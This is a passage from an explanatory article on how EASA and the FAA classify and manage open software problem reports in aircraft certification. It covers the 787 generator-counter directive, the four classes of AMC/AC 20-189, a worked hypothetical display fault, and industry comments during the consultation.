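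### Software faults that authorities judged unsafe

Authorities have also issued directives for software problems that they did consider unsafe. A November 2025 directive concerned a flight-control computer on the Airbus A320. An earlier one, about the Boeing 787's electrical system, shows how an authority can let an aircraft keep flying with a dangerous fault in its software.

Each of the 787's generators has a control unit with a software counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power. When the counter overflows, the unit goes into a failsafe mode and its generator stops supplying power. The FAA did not explain the 248-day figure, but it fits a common type of counter. A signed 32-bit counter that goes up by one every hundredth of a second overflows after 2³¹ counts, or about 248.6 days.

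The aircraft has four main control units, but having several gives no protection against this fault because they all share it. If they were switched on together, they would all go into failsafe mode at the same time, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, even in flight. The FAA considered that this could lead to loss of control.

Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing and told the FAA. It sent instructions to operators on 19 and 20 April 2015, and the FAA issued its directive on 23 April (Federal Register, 2015). The FAA decided the danger justified acting without first asking for public comments. From 1 May, airlines had to switch off each 787's electrical power at least once every 120 days. Aircraft already past that limit had seven days to comply.

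This procedure left the faulty code in place but prevented the condition that triggered the fault. The interval also left a wide margin, since an aircraft that missed one shutdown but had the next on time would have been powered for only 240 days. Each shutdown took about an hour of work, which the FAA estimated would cost $85. The directive affected 28 aircraft registered in the United States.

The FAA called the directive an interim measure because Boeing was still developing corrected software. In August 2017, after the software was ready, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2017) proposed requiring airlines to install it. The final order, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), took effect on 20 November 2018, more than three and a half years after Boeing's first instructions to operators.

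So the 787's fault, the more dangerous of the two, stayed in some aircraft for longer than Boeing had planned to leave the MAX's disagree alert uncorrected. But the 787's operators knew about the fault and exactly what would trigger it, and they were legally required to prevent it, while most airlines flying the MAX did not know their aircraft had a fault.

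## 2020 and 2022: one scheme for Europe and the United States

In 2020 EASA replaced the numbered types with four classes of open problem, and in 2022 the FAA adopted the same four. EASA's *AMC/GM (ED decisions)* lists AMC 20-189 as published on 23 July 2020 and applicable from 1 January 2021. The FAA published AC 20-189 on 16 September 2022. The two authorities developed the technical content together, so a manufacturer that wants approval from both can sort its open problems once.

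The *Explanatory Note to Decision 2020/010/R* (2020) gives EASA's reasons for the change. Besides the inconsistencies between software, hardware and systems, European and American guidance differed, and years of use had shown that companies could misread the European instructions. The new text replaced EASA's instructions in the 2011 memorandum and a companion memorandum on hardware, as well as the corresponding material in the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines*.

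### Legal status and scope

"AMC" stands for "acceptable means of compliance", so AMC 20-189 describes one way of satisfying the binding regulations. A company can use another way only if EASA approves it for the particular product or piece of equipment.

"AC" stands for "advisory circular". The circular is voluntary guidance, and the FAA will not treat a departure from it as a separate ground for enforcement. But a company that uses the circular should follow every part that applies, unless the FAA accepts a substitute. For example, a manufacturer can't rely on the clause that lets a serious problem stay open and then skip the report that explains why it is acceptable.

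Both documents cover only systems that could contribute to a Major or worse failure condition, whereas EASA's 2011 draft also covered software whose worst effect was Minor. The new guidance adds to the existing standards without relaxing them, so a company using DO-178C, for example, still has to write a Software Accomplishment Summary.

Both authorities also want a company to put any fault it finds after approval through the same problem reporting process, and to correct any wider weakness in its methods that the fault reveals. Boeing's missing alert on the 737 MAX was such a fault, and the narrow retest of 2015 might have been one such weakness.

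EASA attached explanations and examples to its document as guidance material. The FAA issued AC 00-71, *Best Practices for Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), on the same day as AC 20-189. Its record page describes it as a complement to AC 20-189, and it is not binding either.

As of December 2026, neither authority appears to have revised its main document. In November 2026 the FAA still listed AC 20-189 as active, with its original date. EASA's document is part of a larger collection. As of June 2026, EASA had amended that collection four times since 2020. The latest amendment, from 2022, dealt with lightning, radio interference and multi-core processors, and the text on open problems is still marked only with the amendment that introduced it.

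### The four classes

The table gives shortened definitions of the classes, from highest priority to lowest, with the older types that EASA matched to each.

| Class | Definition | Older types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significant | The problem has an actual or potential effect on a function that may lead to a Major, Hazardous or Catastrophic failure condition, or it may affect compliance with the operating rules | Usually Type 0, and some problems that companies had put in Type 1A |
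| Functional | The problem has an actual or potential effect on a function of the equipment, system or aircraft | Types 1A and 1B |
| Process | The company departed from its development process, or the process was deficient, and this cannot affect safety or function | Type 3A, unless the departure could create a failure or stop the company from detecting one |
| Life-cycle data | Something the company produced during development, such as a requirement or a design document, is deficient, and the problem has no link to a failure of process | Types 2 and 3B |

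The operating rules govern how airlines fly their aircraft and what equipment the aircraft must carry, so a problem can be Significant without endangering a flight. For example, a fault that stops a flight recorder from working might not affect the crew's ability to fly, but an airline may need a working recorder to operate the aircraft legally.

The "Life-cycle data" class covers component faults that cannot affect safety or function, as well as problems in paperwork. The fuel computer's calculation that would go wrong only at a temperature the fuel cannot reach was formerly Type 2 and would now normally be in this class.

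A company gives each open problem one class, and if more than one fits, it chooses the highest. EASA calls this the most important clarification of the old scheme. EASA gives the example of a missing or incorrect requirement, which looks like a deficiency in a document. The company can classify it as Life-cycle data only after ruling out Significant, Functional and Process, in that order. If the missing requirement was for the fuel gauge to go blank after a loss of power, the pilots may see a false reading, and the effect of that reading determines the class.

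Under the new scheme, a fault that leads to a Minor failure condition is Functional, unless it affects compliance with the operating rules, and the company may leave it open. A literal reading of the 2011 draft put such faults in Type 0. Companies that want to separate them from problems with no safety effect can divide the Functional class in two, and EASA suggests the names "Functional 1" and "Functional 2".

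A company can add other subclasses, such as one for problems that affect how the crew operates the aircraft. EASA did not make operational problems a separate class because they would have overlapped with Significant and Functional. A company can also add classes for Type 4 problems or any others not covered by the four classes, but these rank below Life-cycle data. It has to describe its scheme in its planning documents.

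The new classes match the old types only approximately. EASA matches Type 3B, which covers harmless departures from plan, to Life-cycle data, but its definition of Life-cycle data excludes problems linked to a departure from the process. Under a literal reading, a Type 3B problem such as the reviewer's old form would be a Process problem. The difference has little effect on approval, since a company can leave problems in either class open, but someone converting an old list by type number alone could misclassify some entries.

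### Why missing tests are more than a process problem

EASA gives the example of a requirement that a company did not completely verify. It concludes that this problem should be classified as Significant or Functional, even though the deficiency was in the company's process. The Process class is only for problems that *cannot* affect safety or function. Without the missing verification, the company does not know whether the software meets the requirement, so it cannot rule out an effect.

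For the fuel computer that the team tested only with long power losses, the company now has to consider what would happen if the gauge stayed on after a short loss. If the crew might then act on a false reading with Major consequences, the problem counts as Significant until the company learns more.

The simplest way to learn more is to run the tests. If the gauge goes blank every time, the company has the evidence it was missing. It may still have a record of why its team missed the tests, which can be classified as Process if the same mistake left no other requirements untested. If the gauge stays on, the company has found a fault in the software. Running the tests may also take less work than arguing that an unmeasured effect is acceptable.

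A better candidate for Process would be a case where a team ran its tests before the planned review of the test instructions. The team departed from the plan, but if the company later reviewed the instructions and found nothing wrong with them, the software and the evidence for it are the same as if the team had followed the plan.

EASA expects a review board to assess Significant, Functional and Process problems. Companies can assess Life-cycle data problems in ordinary peer review and set shorter deadlines for closing them. This saves the board time, but a problem wrongly placed in the lowest class may never reach it.

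### When another company's safeguard counts

The class of a problem depends partly on what already protects the aircraft against it. If the fuel computer has a second program that detects an old reading and blanks the gauge, the supplier can take that program into account, because the supplier controls it, knows how it works and can make sure that later versions still have it. The supplier should record the safeguard alongside the classification.

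When a company classifies a problem, it can count a safeguard that another company controls only if it validates the safeguard with that company and the safeguard remains acceptable as part of the approval. For example, a fuel-computer supplier can't assume that the aircraft will have a separate low-fuel warning, because the warning might use the same faulty reading or its maker might plan to change it.

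For example, most 737 MAX aircraft could not show the disagree alert, so a supplier that counted on it would have been mistaken. Before August 2017, even asking Boeing might not have revealed the fault, but a test on an aircraft without the optional dial would have.

Companies can put the same problem in different classes because they know about and control different safeguards, and both authorities accept this. For example, a supplier may record a problem as Significant while the aircraft manufacturer classifies it as Functional because another system limits the effect.

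Suppliers don't always know how a customer will install their equipment. If a problem could be either Functional or Significant depending on the installation, every company except the applicant for the aircraft itself should choose Significant. If the supplier chooses Significant and the aircraft turns out to have good protection, the manufacturer does an unnecessary assessment. But if the supplier chooses Functional and the aircraft has no protection, the manufacturer may not look closely enough to notice.

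EASA's example of the engine that loses thrust is such a case. The FAA's *AC33.75 1A* defines a failure condition in engine certification by its "engine-level effect". Even a complete loss of power is therefore a minor event, because the engine has not, for example, exploded or caught fire. EASA also treats an in-flight shutdown of a combustion engine as minor during engine certification.

The effect of losing an engine depends on how many engines the aircraft has and what it is doing at the time. A twin-engine airliner can normally continue on its other engine, but a single-engine aircraft has to come down. A software fault could affect both engines of a twin if they run the same software and the same conditions trigger it. An assessment of one engine on its own would miss this, and the engine maker may not know which aircraft will use its engine.

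EASA therefore wants the engine maker to classify the problem as Significant unless it can confirm that the effect on the aircraft is no worse than Minor. The engine maker usually records the assumptions or safeguards behind its judgement in the instructions for installing and operating the engine, where the aircraft manufacturer can check them against its own design.

Suppliers with their own authorisation for a piece of equipment have a similar problem. The technical standard for the equipment sometimes specifies how serious each failure is, but otherwise the supplier has to make its own assumptions about the aircraft. A supplier that underestimates the importance of its equipment will also underestimate the equipment's faults, so the aircraft manufacturer has to check the assumptions as well as the class.

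### Assessing the problem

After classifying a problem, the company assesses its effect on the equipment or the aircraft, starting with whether it calls for any limits. A *functional limitation* is something the equipment can't do properly, such as showing the right fuel quantity just after a loss of power. An *operational restriction* limits how people use the equipment or aircraft. For example, a manufacturer might forbid pilots from using one automatic mode during landing.

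The company also checks whether the problem is related to other open problems, as EASA wanted in 2011. A supplier can look for such links within its own equipment, but only a company that sees several suppliers' lists can find them across systems. This may be why EASA and the FAA want companies to manage open problems on at least three levels: the separately authorised piece of equipment, each system, and the complete aircraft, engine or propeller. The maker of a single item, such as one program inside a computer, still has to manage its problem reports, but does not necessarily need its own process for the open ones.

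For Significant and Functional problems, the company also has to determine the underlying technical cause. This clause covers fewer problems than the 2011 draft, which called for the root cause of every open problem "as far as possible". But the new clause omits that qualification, so it is hard to satisfy when engineers have seen a fault only once and can't reproduce it. A company that doesn't know what triggers a fault will also struggle to write the later summary report, which has to state the conditions under which the problem occurs.

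An organisation that makes several products needs a way to share problem reports between them. If three aircraft types use the same display program, a fault found in one may need correcting in all three. Before the company moves from one stage of development to the next, the reporting process should also deal with problems that can affect later work, so that programmers do not, for example, write code from a requirement that others already know is wrong.

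### What a company must resolve before approval

The *disposition* of a problem is the decision about what to do with it. EASA and the FAA set one condition, for Significant problems only. The company should resolve a Significant problem before approval unless a sufficient mitigation or justification shows that its effect on safety is acceptable, in which case the known problem can still be present at approval.

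The first is that the company has resolved the problem but has not yet held the formal review that closes the report.

In the other case, the fault remains, but the company can show that its effect is acceptable. A mitigation might make the fault less likely to matter, for example by restricting the use of a faulty mode. A justification might be an argument that the conditions for the fault last only a second and the crew has other reliable information. The authorities wrote "mitigation *or* justification", so a good argument can be enough without any new safeguard.

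A mitigation can therefore have three different results:

- If it fully deals with the problem and the company verifies this, the problem is resolved.
- If it leaves an effect no worse than Minor, with no effect on compliance with the operating rules, the problem can be Functional and stay open.
- If it leaves a possible Major, Hazardous or Catastrophic effect, the problem remains Significant, and the company has to show that this effect is acceptable.

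Neither document defines "sufficient" or "acceptable" with a number. The probability targets for failure conditions are of limited help, because engineers have no agreed way to calculate how often a design error will cause a failure. They can sometimes estimate how often the triggering conditions occur, such as a particular sensor failing during an approach, and use that estimate in their argument. Otherwise the decision depends on engineering judgement, and the company may need to discuss it with the authority.

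Functional, Process and Life-cycle data problems have no equivalent condition. A company should still assess and report them, but neither document requires it to resolve them before approval. Reclassifying a problem from Significant to Functional therefore removes the only condition that could require the company to resolve it first. A company under pressure to deliver has a reason to reclassify problems this way, so reviewers should examine its evidence for doing so at least as closely as its arguments for leaving a Significant problem open.

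Unlike the 2011 draft, the new documents do not call for applicants to set a limit on the number of open problems or a date for correcting each one. Under this guidance alone, a company could leave a harmless fault uncorrected for the life of the aircraft.

### The summary report

The company sets out its open problems in a summary report, which goes to the other companies they affect and to the authority if it asks. The report can be a new document or a collection of existing ones, such as the suppliers' Software Accomplishment Summaries. For every open problem, a reader should be able to find:

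- an identification number
- the affected item, such as a part or document, or the affected process
- a title or short summary
- a description of the problem
- the conditions under which it occurs
- its class
- any known relationships with other open problems

The title and description have to make sense to the companies receiving them. An entry such as "timer not reset in module 14" may be clear to the programmer who wrote it, but an aircraft manufacturer needs to know that the altitude on the display may be out of date.

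The rest of the entry depends on the problem's class. For a Significant problem, the company describes the mitigation or justification that makes the safety effect acceptable. For a Functional problem, it describes the mitigation or justification that reduces the effect to Minor or No Safety Effect. In both cases it lists any functional limitations and operational restrictions. Other companies can use the entry for a Functional problem to challenge the class. For example, a manufacturer can see that the class does not apply to its aircraft if the aircraft lacks a safeguard the classification depends on.

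For a Process problem, the company describes how far it departed from its process, or how the process fell short, in ways that might leave an objective of the development standard unmet. It also has to justify why the error cannot affect safety or function. It must do the same for Life-cycle data problems and for any class it has added, so even a wrong paragraph number in a design document needs a short explanation of why it is harmless.

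The list has no separate entry for the technical cause, although the company is supposed to report it as one of the results of the assessment. In 2011 EASA also wanted the date the company opened each problem report and the date it planned to close it, but the list omits both. Without these dates, an authority can't tell from the summary whether a fault is new or has stayed unresolved through several approvals.

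Suppliers with their own equipment authorisation may leave Process and Life-cycle data problems, such as misprints, off the aircraft manufacturer's list if nobody needs them to approve the installation. The authority can still ask to see every open problem when it assesses the equipment.

### A hypothetical display fault

The following example is hypothetical, including its numbers. A supplier makes a cockpit display that shows altitude from either of two sources, and the pilot can switch between them. The supplier finds that after a switch, the last altitude from the old source can stay on the screen for up to eight seconds with no sign that it is out of date. If the aircraft is descending towards a runway at 700 feet per minute, after eight seconds it will be about 90 feet lower than the display shows.

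The supplier traces the fault to a timer. The software is supposed to blank any altitude that is too old, but switching sources restarts the timer that measures its age. The supplier knows how to correct this but would have to repeat many of its tests, so it wants to leave the problem open.

Nothing else in the display detects that the altitude is old. The supplier's engineers think the effect could be Major or worse in an aircraft with no other protection, but it might be only Minor in one with an independent check on the display. Because the effect depends on the installation, the supplier has to classify the fault as Significant. To support approval of its equipment, it argues that the fault is acceptable only in an aircraft with such a check, and makes the check a condition in its installation manual.

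The aircraft manufacturer has bought a warning computer from a third company that monitors the age of the altitude on each display and can blank it within one second. That would solve most of the problem, but the manufacturer has not confirmed that the monitor can detect this fault. The monitor might, for instance, get the age from the same timer, and then both would be wrong. For now, the manufacturer also classifies the problem as Significant.

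The aircraft manufacturer asks the maker of the warning computer how the monitor works, and learns that it uses a separate clock. The three companies then trigger the fault repeatedly on a test rig, and each time the altitude disappears within one second. In that second, an aircraft descending at 700 feet per minute loses about 12 feet. The manufacturer also confirms that the monitor is part of the design it is submitting for approval and will be on every aircraft of the type.

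The fault still briefly removes the altitude from one pilot's display. The other pilot's display and the standby altimeter keep working, and the manufacturer's safety specialists grade the remaining effect as Minor. The manufacturer can now change the class to Functional. The table shows both companies' final entries.

| Field | Display supplier | Aircraft manufacturer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identification | D-214 | A-031 (supplier's number D-214) |
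| Affected item | Display software, version 3.2 | Both pilots' displays |
| Title | Old altitude stays on screen after a change of source | Altitude briefly disappears after a change of source |
| Description | The display shows the last altitude from the old source without marking it as out of date | The display shows the old altitude until the warning computer blanks it |
| Conditions | A pilot changes the altitude source; the fault lasts up to eight seconds | The same; the old altitude is visible for up to one second |
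| Class | Significant | Functional (Significant until the tests) |
| Related open problems | D-198: the display does not record changes of source, so mechanics may be unable to trace a pilot's complaint | D-198; no open problem in the warning computer affects the monitor |
| Technical cause | Changing the source restarts the timer that measures the age of the altitude | The same |
| Mitigation or justification | The installation manual allows the display only in aircraft with an independent check that removes an old altitude | The monitor blanks the old altitude within one second, which reduces the effect to Minor; the rig tests confirm this |
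| Functional limitations | Altitude is unreliable for eight seconds after a change of source | One pilot may have no altitude for up to eight seconds |
| Operational restrictions | Install only with an independent check | None |
| Extra fields for Process and Life-cycle data problems | Not required | Not required |

If the tests had shown that the monitor used the display's own timer, the problem would have stayed Significant at aircraft level. The manufacturer could have asked the supplier to correct the software and verify the correction before approval. Or it could have tried to justify leaving the fault uncorrected by telling pilots to ignore the altitude for ten seconds after changing the source. That argument would be hard to make, because a pilot who changes the source has probably just noticed a problem with the altitude and may be too busy to remember the instruction.

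The supplier leaves its own entry classified as Significant after the successful tests, because it may sell the same display for another aircraft. If that aircraft has no monitor, the manufacturer will find the fault listed among the supplier's most serious open problems, along with the condition that the aircraft does not meet.

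## What manufacturers and regulators disputed while the scheme was written

EASA and the FAA published a joint draft of the new guidance, EASA's *Regular update of AMC-20* (2018), on 24 August 2018 and took comments until 5 October. They published their replies on 23 July 2020 in EASA's *Regular update of AMC-20* (2020), which reprints every comment with the authorities' answer and decision.

According to EASA's summary, 33 authorities, companies and associations made 420 comments, and none of them expressed disagreement or raised any controversy. Those figures include comments on a separate draft about electronic hardware, and only about 100 concern problem reports.

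The comments are hard to reconcile with the summary's claim that nobody disagreed. Textron Aviation, an aircraft manufacturer, wrote that the draft would "directly contradict" the industry's standard for aircraft systems. Three trade associations, AIA, ASD and the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), jointly sent 48 comments on problem reports, listed in GAMA's *Regular update of AMC-20* (2018). They marked 14 as major, and the authorities rejected five of those outright. The summary is fair in a looser sense, because most commenters wanted a single scheme for Europe and the United States, but they disagreed about how much work it should create and what companies could leave out.

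The draft had five classes. The authorities called the top one "Potential Safety" and later renamed it "Significant". They also replaced the bottom two, "Documentary" and "Other", with "Life-cycle data".

### Whether a safeguard should lower the class

Under the draft, a supplier classifying a fault could count safeguards it controlled, but not those the aircraft manufacturer controlled. It also had to consider the worst effect on the aircraft that it could foresee. GAMA and its partners wanted both rules deleted, calling them burdensome and a significant change from current practice. They argued that the company responsible for each product should judge the fault's effect on that product.

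Astronautics, an equipment maker, made a narrower objection about faults that have a Major effect in one equipment set-up and a Minor effect in all others. It argued that a supplier should be able to classify such a fault as Functional if the supplier and its customer agree in writing never to use the set-up that makes the effect Major.

Rolls-Royce thought the draft was too lenient. It wanted safeguards to count as a reason for leaving a fault open, but never as a reason for lowering the fault's class. It worried that companies would assume a safeguard still existed without checking. For example, a company might classify a software fault as Functional because hardware limits its effect. If another team later changes the hardware, nobody may think to recheck the fault.

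The authorities gave the associations part of what they wanted. They let a supplier count another company's safeguard if the supplier validates it with that company. They also kept a more specific version of the worst-case rule, which says a supplier should choose Significant if the class could be either Functional or Significant depending on the installation. Counting validated safeguards is better than the draft, which would have made a supplier ignore a protection that both companies had tested, and better than the proposed deletion, which would have removed the rule against relying on one that nobody had checked.

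The authorities made no change in response to Rolls-Royce's proposal. EASA replied that if safeguards didn't count, most open problems would be classified as Significant, and the essential ones would be less visible. That concern is reasonable, but the authorities gave no figures for how many problems would move into that category. The proposal would probably not have forced companies to correct many more faults, because a safeguard that reduces an effect to Minor would normally justify leaving the problem open. The main drawback would have been a longer list of Significant problems.

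Rolls-Royce was right about the risk of a safeguard disappearing. The authorities answered that companies are responsible for recording their safeguards and keeping them in place, but the final guidance has no explicit step for reclassifying a problem when a safeguard changes. Companies could record two classes for each problem, one before safeguards and one after, though neither side suggested this in their exchange. An authority could then concentrate on the problems that are still serious with safeguards in place, and a company changing its design could see which problems had a lower class only because of the old design.

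A commenter using the name MGHILL raised a related difficulty. Software in modern aircraft can compensate for a failure so well that the crew never notices it, and the aircraft flies normally but has less protection against the next failure. MGHILL wanted a separate class for such problems, with a fairly high priority. The authorities replied that they belong in Life-cycle data if the company has confirmed that they have no potential effect once safeguards are counted and that they are not linked to a process deficiency. They added that the company could create a subclass for them.

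That puts a lost layer of protection in the same class as a misprint. A subclass would make the problem easier to find, but a review board still wouldn't have to assess it. MGHILL's concern deserved a better answer, at least for functions where a second failure could be dangerous.

### Whether a company must know the cause

The authorities wanted companies to determine the underlying technical cause of every open problem in the two highest classes. The associations objected that finding the cause can take much longer than fixing the problem, and that engineers can often devise a sound safeguard without fully understanding the cause. They proposed requiring only "sufficient understanding" of it. Astronautics made the same objection in almost the same words.

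The point about time is weak. The authorities pointed out that the rule about causes covers only problems still open at approval. If fixing a problem is quicker than investigating it, the company can fix it, verify the fix and close the report.

The point about safeguards is stronger, but it depends on the safeguard. Suppose a fuel gauge has frozen several times, always after a brief loss of power, so engineers add a circuit that blanks the gauge whenever the power drops. If the real cause is a memory fault that a power loss happens to trigger, something else might trigger it too, and the gauge could freeze in steady flight, when the circuit wouldn't blank it. But if the supplier removes the faulty function and the aircraft doesn't need it, the cause hardly matters.

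The authorities conceded in their reply that a safeguard might be acceptable even if nobody has found the cause, depending on the case. But they rejected the proposed wording and left the clause unchanged. They were right to keep the stricter rule as the default, since a company facing a deadline could easily persuade itself that it understood the fault well enough. The guidance would have been clearer if it had included the exception, because a company with a fault it can't reproduce has to look through the consultation replies to learn that the authorities might accept its argument.

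### Whether companies must assess faults in combination

In the guidance material attached to the draft, the top class included problems that could cause or *contribute to* a Major or worse failure condition. The associations wanted to delete "contributing to". They pointed out that a fault with a Minor effect on its own could have a Major effect when combined with another fault, so the phrase would greatly increase the number of problems in the top class. They added that assessing combinations could burden companies and authorities.

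The burden could be large. A company with 20 open problems has 190 possible pairs to consider, and one with 300 has 44,850, not counting groups of three or more. In practice engineers can ignore most pairs, because the two faults affect unrelated functions or can't occur together. But they need a method for deciding which ones to ignore.

The authorities kept the phrase. They replied that the same words appear in the clause defining which systems the guidance covers, and that companies should already be looking for relationships between open problems under a separate clause. Their reply explains the consistent wording but doesn't address the complaint about the work involved.

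Even so, the authorities had the better case. Two faults that are each harmless can be dangerous together, as with a stale fuel gauge and a late low-fuel warning, and deleting two words would not have removed that risk. The associations would have been more persuasive if they had asked how far companies needed to search for such combinations, which the final guidance still doesn't specify.

Germany's aviation authority, the Luftfahrt-Bundesamt, asked why the draft had no process for managing problem reports at the level of the whole aircraft. It was asking about problems that appear only when systems are put together, such as two systems that each meet their own specification but are incompatible, or cockpit controls that behave inconsistently from one system to the next. The authorities answered that this was outside the scope of the document, which covered systems, software and electronic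 hardware. They kept a clause requiring companies to manage *open* problem reports at aircraft level, but that helps only if someone has already recorded the incompatibility as a problem.

### Whether many open problems are a warning in themselves

Rodrigo Magalhaes of ANAC, Brazil's civil aviation authority, noticed that the draft, unlike the existing guidance, didn't address the number of open problems. He wrote that a large number of problems is harder to analyse as a whole and may be a sign of immature software. An authority might then want more work before certification, or a "burndown plan" for reducing the number in later versions. He asked for a clause that ANAC could cite when needed.

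The omission was deliberate. In its explanation of the draft, EASA wrote that better guidance on managing problem reports would save the two authorities from discussing reduction plans or numerical targets with applicants. The guidance was meant to get companies to deal with problems early enough to keep the total from growing.

The authorities told ANAC that they fully agreed with its concern, had added an introductory paragraph to make their reasoning visible, and could still request a burndown plan in particular cases. But the paragraph in EASA's final text is about managing problems consistently and on time, so that nobody overlooks critical ones. It doesn't mention the number of open problems, so ANAC didn't get the text it had asked for to cite.

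ANAC had the better argument. Even if a company has justified each of 300 problems separately, the authority has good reason to wonder how many others the company's engineers missed. ANAC wanted a large count to lead to further questions. It hadn't asked for a fixed limit, which would be a bad idea because companies could meet it by merging reports.

The authorities' experience supports ANAC. GE Aviation's UK branch asked them to delete a sentence suggesting that companies could set shorter deadlines for closing documentation problems, because it considered the suggestion too subjective. The authorities refused because, in their experience, companies otherwise leave these problems open indefinitely and the total keeps growing. Patmos, a certification consultancy, similarly claims in *How AMC/AC 20-189 Stops “Un-Accomplishment Summaries”* that many applicants submitted long lists of unresolved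 problems without classifying them. Patmos gives no figures and has an interest in making the new guidance seem necessary.

### How much of the list to pass on

The draft required companies to prepare a summary report with the same set of details for every open problem. The associations called compiling all of them at aircraft level a "huge burden" for applicants and authorities. They wanted the report to focus on problems in the top two classes that affected the next company up the chain. They also wanted the record of a problem to stay with the supplier if the supplier had already dealt with it through a safeguard.

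Astronautics wrote that one piece of equipment could have hundreds of open problems with Minor effects or none. It added that some were so specific to the software or hardware that the supplier couldn't explain them to its customer, and asked for permission to group them with less detail.

The authorities compromised by letting a company assemble its report from its suppliers' existing summaries. The company can also filter out lesser problems at higher levels, as long as the applicant and the authority can still see the full lists. The draft said the report should contain the details of each problem, but the final text says it should "provide access to" them. The authorities also told Astronautics that having many problems, or finding them difficult to explain, was not a reason to leave them unreported.

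This removes most of the clerical work without hiding anything, and it is better than what the associations proposed. If the records of problems with safeguards stayed with the supplier, the aircraft manufacturer couldn't check whether those safeguards worked in its aircraft, and it would have an incomplete list when looking for dangerous combinations. Astronautics' point about obscure faults supports fuller reporting, because if a supplier can't explain a fault to its customer, the customer can't check the claim that the fault is harmless.

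Bombardier suggested that the company receiving the reports should decide which problems it wanted reported. This has some appeal, since an aircraft manufacturer knows its own aircraft best. But the authorities replied that a supplier may not know which other companies a problem affects, and they kept the supplier responsible for describing problems so that anyone affected could understand them. That seems right for equipment that a supplier sells to several manufacturers, some of which may become customers later.

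The associations also wanted to limit the applicant's responsibility for its suppliers. At a July 2018 meeting, they had shown the authorities that several customers were auditing the same equipment makers' processes, even though those processes were already approved. They proposed making the applicant responsible only for suppliers without an approved process. The authorities refused, but explained that being responsible for a supplier does not always mean auditing it. An applicant that is confident in a supplier's reporting does not need to oversee that supplier further. This approach addresses the repeated audits while keeping one company responsible for the whole supply chain.

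### Categories that kept faults out of sight

T. Reeve, who had clients in the industry, submitted the most troubling comments through the FAA. Reeve wrote that many clients put requirements in categories such as "product improvement" or "enhancement" when they had included them in the official set but never fully implemented or tested them. The companies reasoned that the aircraft didn't need the function yet. Reeve thought these were missing features that belonged in problem reports.

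According to Reeve, many clients also had categories that did not appear in their written plans. An outsider could find them only by watching someone search for every record that wasn't closed. The hidden items included functional faults and failures to comply with the rules, and the authority never got to review them. The companies maintained that their own change control boards, which approve changes to the software, were entitled to decide this.

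This is one person's account, without names or numbers, but the associations reported something similar. GAMA wrote that some organisations had classified code problems, such as departures from coding standards, as Type 4 under the older scheme, then used that label to justify not reviewing the problems with the manufacturer's authorised representative.

The draft's lowest class, "Other", was for problems with no effect on safety or function and no link to a deficient process or document. The associations couldn't tell which problems would be left for it, and Rolls-Royce called the name vague, so the authorities removed the class. Reeve warned that many clients would class missing requirements as documentation problems, and the authorities added an example to the guidance material to prevent this.

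Companies can still add low-ranking classes of their own, but they have to justify every problem below Functional. Embraer, the Brazilian aircraft manufacturer, had argued that problems in "Other" needed no justification because the class was defined to exclude any effect on safety or function. That would have let a company classify a fault as harmless without showing that it was.

Embraer also asked the authorities to clarify a passage about how much evidence a justification needed. Under that passage, a statement of engineering judgement could be enough in simple cases, while more complex ones might need additional tests or analysis. The authorities decided they couldn't define "simple" and "complex" clearly, so they deleted the passage. Companies therefore have to write more justifications than under the draft, with less guidance on what to put in them.

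On "product improvements", the authorities agreed with Reeve that companies should write a problem report for any requirement they haven't fully tested. They also wrote that the applicant should not hide any class of open problem and should describe its full scheme to the authority. But they said improvements and enhancements are by definition not problem reports, so the guidance doesn't cover them.

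That boundary makes sense. For example, another supplier, Ultra Electronics, asked how to classify the replacement of an obsolete component. The authorities replied that this was not a problem report, and it would be odd to make a company justify it as a fault. But the company itself decides what counts as an improvement. If it wrongly labels an unfinished requirement an improvement, the rule against hidden classes doesn't help, because on paper the category contains no problem reports.

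Reeve therefore had the better argument. Reeve proposed that companies decide what to do about every open record and give all the records to the authority. This might give the authority too many records that are only ideas for future versions. A milder rule would let companies keep a separate list of improvements but require them to disclose it, so that the authority could sample the entries. The authorities made no change in response to Reeve's comment.

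### Faults in software that several products share

When a team finds a fault in shared software or hardware, other products may have it too, including some already in service. FAA Consulting, a private company that is not part of the FAA, said that DO-178C, the equivalent hardware standard and the associated guidance did not require applicants to consider this, and that the gap had existed for a long time.

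EASA's 2011 draft covered companies that move software to a new aircraft and have to reassess the faults they already know about. FAA Consulting raised the opposite case, in which a company finds a new fault in software that other products already use. It proposed a clause under which companies would notify the teams responsible for those products, for example by opening a linked problem report for each one.

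The authorities accepted the idea and reworded the proposal, which became the final guidance's clause on sharing problem reports between products. The argument for sharing was strong, because telling another team about a fault takes little effort and can keep that team from discovering it in flight.

The rewritten clause is somewhat weaker than the proposal, though. FAA Consulting's version said that a company may need to evaluate whether the fault exists in other products. The authorities kept the sharing of information but dropped the explicit reference to evaluation. Their clause also covers only products developed "within an organisation". If two competing manufacturers buy the same operating system and one finds a fault, the clause doesn't require it to tell the other. The operating system's supplier would have to do that, under the separate rule about informing affected companies, once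 it learned of the fault.

### Why the definition stops at approval

GE Aviation's UK branch objected to the definition of an open problem report as one not closed *at the time of approval*. It argued that a problem recorded the day after approval is also open, and proposed removing the reference to approval. The authorities replied that this was correct "from a logical perspective", but that they had chosen the definition deliberately because approval is when they request and assess these reports.

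The authorities' definition is more practical because an approval decision needs a fixed list, and under GE's definition the list would change with every new report. But under the authorities' definition, a company that finds a fault just after approval doesn't have to follow the rules for open problems, including the written justification, unless the fault is still open at the next approval.

The associations also wanted to remove the clause that puts problems found after approval through the normal reporting process, or to replace it with a reference to the existing rules for aircraft in service. The authorities kept the clause so that companies would have a complete record when they next applied for a major change. They also kept a requirement to correct any wider weakness in the process that a new fault reveals. GE wanted to delete this requirement because a company might have no plans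 to update its process documents, and the associations wanted to let companies wait for a future update. The authorities replied that they had set no deadline, but that waiting would let similar faults accumulate.

The authorities removed two other clauses from the draft after agreeing with the associations that other rules already covered them. Under these clauses, suppliers with their own equipment authorisation needed a way to record problems reported by outsiders, including airlines, and a way to send new problems relevant to airworthiness to the companies installing the equipment and to the authority. Avoiding duplicate rules is sensible, but anyone reading the guidance alone no longer learns that a supplier has these duties.

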